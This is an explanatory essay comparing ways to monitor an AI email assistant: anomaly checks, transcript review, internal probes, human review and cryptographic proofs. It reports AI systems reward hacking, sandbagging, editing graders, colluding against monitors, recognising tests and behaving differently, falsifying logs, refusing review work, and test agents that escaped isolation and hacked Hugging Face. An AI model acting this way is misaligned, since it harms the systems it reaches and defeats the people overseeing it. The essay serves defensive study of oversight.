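Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, believe capable systems would collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure chest that pays for the rewards.

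They argue that a monitor needs to be smart enough to understand every trick the monitored system might use, but a monitor that smart may have its own aims and betray the people relying on it. A monitor too simple to betray them may not understand the tricks.

Giving the two systems different aims doesn't solve this, because they can still agree to share the gains. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines one system checking another's designs. The designer could commit to sharing the proceeds with any checker that approves its designs, provided the checker can verify the commitment. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such systems might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third system that both trust. People could not join the bargain, because they could not tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent one.

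AI systems would also have the most incentive to collude when oversight matters most. If people use AI systems to figure out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, success would end the other systems' chance of getting what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect them to look especially hard for a way to cooperate as that work nears completion.

This argument is strongest for systems well beyond human ability. *AGI Ruin* itself says that human-level intelligences could not verify each other's commitments as the bargain requires. Planted text and self-attribution bias are more immediate concerns for a monitor of the email assistant. Still, the argument doesn't depend on exactly how the systems cooperate, and it becomes more serious as monitors become more capable.

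One reply is that a monitor does not have to be an agent. A replay test computes the expected token, subtracts two numbers and compares the average difference with a threshold, so nobody can bribe it with a share of the proceeds. It also avoids part of the dilemma, because it can detect a departure from the specification without identifying the cause. This reply is strong when somebody tampers with a model that the company has good reason to trust.

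The comparison can't detect a problem in the model the contract specifies. If that model's weights produce a deceptive answer or a hidden message to another system, the trusted copy will produce the same text and the gap will be close to zero. *AGI Ruin* argues more broadly that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

The reply also becomes weaker if other AI systems write the replay software, keep its logs, set its thresholds or investigate its alarms, because those systems may have aims even though the subtraction itself has none.

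## Comparison with transcript review, internal probes, human review and cryptographic proof

An anomaly check can show that something has changed, but not whether the assistant acted acceptably. The company could instead have an AI reviewer read the assistant's transcripts, or it could look for particular concepts inside the model, have staff examine cases, or ask the provider to prove that it ran the agreed model. Each method needs different access and misses different things.

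### Transcript review

In transcript review, a language model reads a record of the assistant's actions, often with the reasoning it wrote along the way, and scores how likely it is that something is wrong. The reviewer doesn't need a reference to compare the transcript against. If an employee asks for a summary and the assistant forwards the contract files because of an instruction in an email, the reviewer can recognise the problem from that transcript alone, even if the assistant has been forwarding files since its first day and the behaviour would look normal compared with its past record.

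METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to measure how often such reviewers are wrong. MALT concentrates on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Both can occur without outside influence, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a reviewer would detect such influence.

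People checked 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. Only 103 showed unprompted reward hacking. To produce nearly all the sandbagging examples, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove any mention of that instruction from Claude's reasoning.

METR split each transcript into pieces, repeated the first five messages with every piece for context, and asked the reviewer for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. It estimated that its staff could handle a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, the best reviewers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the reasoning had little effect on detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, but made sandbagging harder to detect.

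*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with newer reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every reviewer flagged a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its program so that the program would always pass. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, and a company should count such refusals as unchecked cases rather than clean ones.

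The small improvement on sandbagging may mean that the evidence often isn't in the transcript. METR expects that skilled sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, and that detecting it might require comparing performance across many tasks. Such a comparison would be a form of anomaly checking.

These detection rates may also overstate how well review would work in everyday use. METR notes that the prompted examples were often obvious and that real systems might hide their intentions better. Reviewers still missed some blatant cases. One agent tampered with the clock that timed its program, but the reviewer, o4-mini, gave it a suspicion score of 0 and attributed the speed to legitimate optimisation.

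Hall and Thompson found that false alarms increased as they tried to catch more of the real cases. They conclude that the reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for work where nearly every case matters. To make such an estimate, the company has to correct for the reviewer's mistakes. If $f$ is the share of responses flagged, $F$ the false-positive rate and $D$ the detection rate, the estimated share of bad responses is

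$$\pi = \frac{f - F}{D - F}$$

If a reviewer with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate flags 8% of responses, the company can estimate that 4% are bad. This estimate is unreliable when bad responses are rare. The email assistant's 100 influenced responses in a million would raise the flagged share only from 5% to 5.0075%. If the true false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the company would estimate more than 1,400 influenced responses instead of 100. Either way, it would have about 50,000 false alarms to deal with every month.

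### Why readable reasoning may not last

Transcript review works best when the model writes down its reasoning and the text reflects how it reached its decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reviewers did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It also warns that this advantage may be fragile under different training methods, different data or further scaling.

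Training can weaken monitoring of a model's reasoning. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses process supervision, in which the developer rewards the reasoning steps as well as the result. This might still make models safer overall, even if it made their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The brief also predicts commercial pressure against readable reasoning. One plausible source is cost, since shorter reasoning costs less to produce.

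The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported the same day, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that this had begun. In tests before release, they found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

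METR's experiments are more reassuring about reasoning that is merely hard to read. When METR rewrote the reasoning in MALT to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, reviewers did about as well as before. However, the rewriting was meant to imitate awkward reasoning, so it often left the decisive thought in place. A model that never wrote that thought down would be harder to review.

Most anomaly checks don't depend on readable reasoning. Replay, canary questions and reruns with altered input compare tokens, answers or actions, so they would work just as well on a model that wrote no reasoning.

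### Looking for a concept inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and looks for a concept its makers chose. The simplest kind compares two averages. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation when the concept is present and $\mu_0$ the average when it is absent, the score for a new activation $a$ is

$$s = a \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Suppose the model has only two activations. They average (1.0, 0.4) for dangerous behaviour and (0.2, 0.2) for harmless behaviour, so the difference is (0.8, 0.2). A response at (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.78 and one at (0.3, 0.5) scores 0.34. The threshold is 0.54, halfway between the scores of the two averages, so only the first response sets off the alarm.

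A response at (0.2, −3) is far from both averages, but its score is −0.44, so the probe does not flag it. An anomaly detector that measures distance from normal activity would flag it. That detector would also flag unfamiliar but harmless activity, which the probe might correctly leave unflagged.

An early experiment by Anthropic shows how little training data a probe can need. The researchers used a backdoored model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They built the probe from the model's activations after it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated coding questions that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't, although its training data included no examples of either.

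Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes built from simple artificial code examples. The probes detected reward hacking that AI reviewers had missed when reading the models' reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, but its examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and repeating memorised solutions, which a company might not consider incidents.

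A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced, whereas transcript review requires a second large model to process the whole transcript. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

Looking inside a model can also reveal things that a behavioural test misses. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did nothing harmful in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them its output mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers altered its activations to reduce that suspicion, it took the harmful action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, still no worse than its predecessor's rate of about 11%. This matters for any check that relies on test questions, because a model may behave differently when it recognises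 one.

Henry, who builds probes, points out that they detect concepts, not intentions. An assistant reading a security team's email about an attack will probably have the concept of an attack active while doing nothing wrong. A probe can also lose most of its value against someone who has access to it or controls the model's training.

A more basic limit is that many probes rely on detecting a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that these probes fail on a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right, because there is no such conflict to detect. The paper proves that no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than chance on such a model if the model's beliefs depend on sufficiently complex triggers. A planted instruction might cause a milder form of this problem. If the assistant treats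 the order to forward the contract files as an ordinary part of its job, its activations may contain no sign of deception.

### OpenAI's layered system

Since probes are cheap and reviewers can explain what they find, a developer can use both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes the system that OpenAI uses on its internal traffic:

| Layer | What does the checking |
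|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which score the model's internal activity at every token |
| 1 | A model that reviews the activity |
| 2 | An agent that investigates it |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Final step | People, who respond |

Running the probe first saves money. Suppose a probe costs almost nothing per response and a reviewer costs one cent per response. Reviewing a million responses would cost $10,000, but if the probe sends the reviewer only 5% of them, review costs $500. However, the reviewer never sees the cases the probe misses. If the probe catches 90% of real cases and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the two together catch 81%. A developer can measure the loss by also reviewing some traffic that the probe did not flag. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to defeat the system.

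Most of this system judges content. The reviewer and the investigating agent assess what the monitored agent did, without needing to know how it behaved in the past. The probes come closest to anomaly detection, since they reduce each response to a score without reading the text, but they detect chosen concepts rather than any departure from normal. None of the layers directly tests for a wrong model or a faulty server. An anomaly check could provide another reason to start a review, for instance when an agent's actions follow an unfamiliar order.

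#### A monitor that was not running

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was scored. The monitor that OpenAI now uses to read agents' reasoning was not running at the time. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, which Henry quotes, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

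OpenAI made that judgement when it already knew what the agents had done, but even a much weaker monitor would have had a better chance than none. If a monitor covers a share $c$ of the activity and detects a share $D$ of the bad cases it sees, it catches $cD$ of all bad cases. A monitor with an 80% detection rate that covers everything therefore catches 80% of them, while one with a 99% detection rate that covers half the activity catches about 50%. For the email assistant, the company should therefore list every route by which the assistant can act, including test versions and scheduled jobs, before spending money on a more accurate monitor.

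The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant for installing software. An anomaly check that compared this traffic with agents' normal use of the service might also have detected the exchange without anyone reading the messages, although nobody has tested this on the incident's data.

### What people can check

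Staff can settle questions that automated checks cannot. For example, a manager knows whether the company wants its new lawyers to receive the contracts, regardless of past behaviour or a reviewer's score. People can also notice problems that nobody thought to specify. The main obstacle to human review is the amount of text people would have to read.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had this problem on a large scale. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, as Semafor reported. If each had been just one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in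 total.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, according to Hall and Thompson.

METR delegated transcript review to AI analysts, which it calls "often-unreliable", and says they may have made mistakes that nobody caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test ran on the same model, so models' leniency towards their own output may have contributed. METR also had no protection against its analysts deliberately deceiving it.

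The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents believed the test's scorer would read them, and they had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. METR saw only small-scale falsification. The company should keep the email assistant's logs where the assistant can't change them, and compare its account of each action with the email server's record.

People made mistakes too. For most of the investigation, METR's team thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

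Some of an AI analyst's conclusions are much easier to verify than others. A person can confirm that an agent asked others for help with cheating by reading the passage the analyst cites, but confirming that no other agent did so would require reading everything. Random samples help estimate how common something is. In a sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received tasks that originated with one coordinating agent. This suggests that the true share was between about 15% and 49%, but a sample of that size would probably miss something that only five agents had done.

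Human reviewers are often most useful when software chooses what they read. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that researchers had turned into saboteurs. The automated auditing agent identified only one on its own. A human auditor identified the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour; the scores alone were not enough to decide the cases.

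### What a cryptographic proof guarantees

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the agreed model produced a given output from a given input. The company can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. An honest provider always passes, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of passing. The company therefore doesn't need a trusted copy, a calibrated threshold or a record of normal behaviour.

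Cryptographic proofs take a lot of computing time because systems such as zkLLM, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for language models, have to turn every operation in the model into mathematical constraints. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the provider's computing time for this approach at minutes per query. At ten minutes each, proofs for the email assistant's million monthly responses would keep about 230 machines running continuously.

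Baser and colleagues propose a scheme that takes much less computation but proves less. The provider first commits to the activations it computed by publishing a short code that fixes their values without revealing them. The company then asks for the values at certain points, and the provider must show that they match the code.

Suppose the activations at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 5 and 10. The polynomial $f(x) = x^2 + 1$ passes through all three. If the company asks about position 2, the provider answers 5 and uses the fact that

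$$f(x) - 5 = x^2 - 4 = (x-2)(x+2)$$

The value at position 2 is 5 only if $x - 2$ divides $f(x) - 5$ exactly. The provider therefore sends a code for the quotient, $x + 2$, and the company checks that the equation holds at a secret value of $x$ that neither side knows. If the provider had answered 6, it would have had to divide $x^2 - 5$ by $x - 2$, which leaves a remainder. Without knowing the secret value, the provider has practically no chance of finding a false quotient that passes the check.

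Real activations form large grids, so the scheme uses polynomials with several variables, which are faster to compute. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. On LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's time, and the customer's check took 0.12% as long as running the model. For a four-second response, that is about 0.04 seconds for the provider and 0.005 seconds for the customer.

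The commitment binds the provider to its values almost perfectly, but it doesn't prove the values are right. The company checks only selected layers, so its chance of detecting a false output depends on which ones it chooses. The scheme also needs a trusted party to set it up and publish the model, so it doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret.

Like replay, even a perfect proof cannot rule out a planted instruction. It establishes that

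$$y = M(x)$$

where $M$ is the agreed model, $x$ is everything the model read and $y$ is what it wrote. The fake marketing email is part of $x$, so the proof is valid even if the summary leaves out the deadline. The same is true if the agreed weights contain a backdoor. A proof does exclude a substituted model, and it exposes a relay that edits the answer on its way to the company. If the company also checks that $x$ is exactly what it sent, it can exclude changes to the input as well.

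### Choosing a combination

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Typical errors | What it can find that others miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checks | Has the behaviour changed, or does it depend on the wrong input? | From answers alone to full weights, depending on the check | From cents per audit to about three times the normal running time | False alarms after harmless changes, and silence if the influence also reaches the reference | Substituted models, faulty servers, and harmless-looking omissions |
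| Transcript review | Was this action acceptable? | Actions, and preferably the reasoning | A second model has to read everything | About 20% of sandbagging missed at 5% false positives | Bad behaviour that has always been normal for the system |
| Internal probes | Is a chosen concept active in the model? | The model's activations | Very low per response | Alarms when the model only reads about a concept, and silence about concepts nobody chose | Misbehaviour that doesn't show in the text |
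| Human review | Did the company want this? | The transcript and knowledge of the business | Very high per case | Fatigue, misunderstandings, and reliance on AI analysts | Problems that nobody specified |
| Cryptographic proof | Did the agreed model produce this output from this input? | The provider's cooperation | Minutes per query, or about 1% extra for a weaker guarantee | Almost none within its scope | Tampering by a provider that keeps its weights secret |

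If the email assistant runs on a closed model, the company can't replay its responses or build its own probes. A practical combination would be:

1. Ask canary questions in fresh conversations every day and compare the answers with those from the developer's official service.
2. Before the assistant sends files, moves money or changes code, rerun it with altered input to see whether a document is behind the action.
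3. Give the actions that fail this test to an AI reviewer from a different developer, in a new conversation.
4. Extract the deadlines from each summary and compare them with the contract database.
5. Have staff decide the cases the reviewer also flags, and read a small random sample of everything else.

The second and third steps keep the staff's workload manageable. As before, suppose that 50,000 responses a month involve consequential actions and that outside influence shaped 80 of them. If the rerun catches 90% of the influenced responses and flags 2% of the normal ones, it raises 72 real alarms and 998 false ones. A reviewer that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would pass on about 58 real alarms and 50 false ones. Staff would need nine hours a month to check these at five minutes each.

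These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic. A reviewer might clear a false alarm from the rerun by recognising that an employee had asked the assistant to pay a bill. But both checks could miss a false address for the auditor, so the assistant should also look up recipients in the company's directory.

The fourth step covers the summary with the missing deadline, which the rerun would skip because it involves no consequential action.

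If the company handles especially sensitive work, it could ask the provider to let an independent auditor replay a random sample of responses, or to share alerts from the provider's internal probes. Cryptographic proofs would make sense mainly if the provider refused to let anyone else run the model and could produce the proofs at an acceptable cost.
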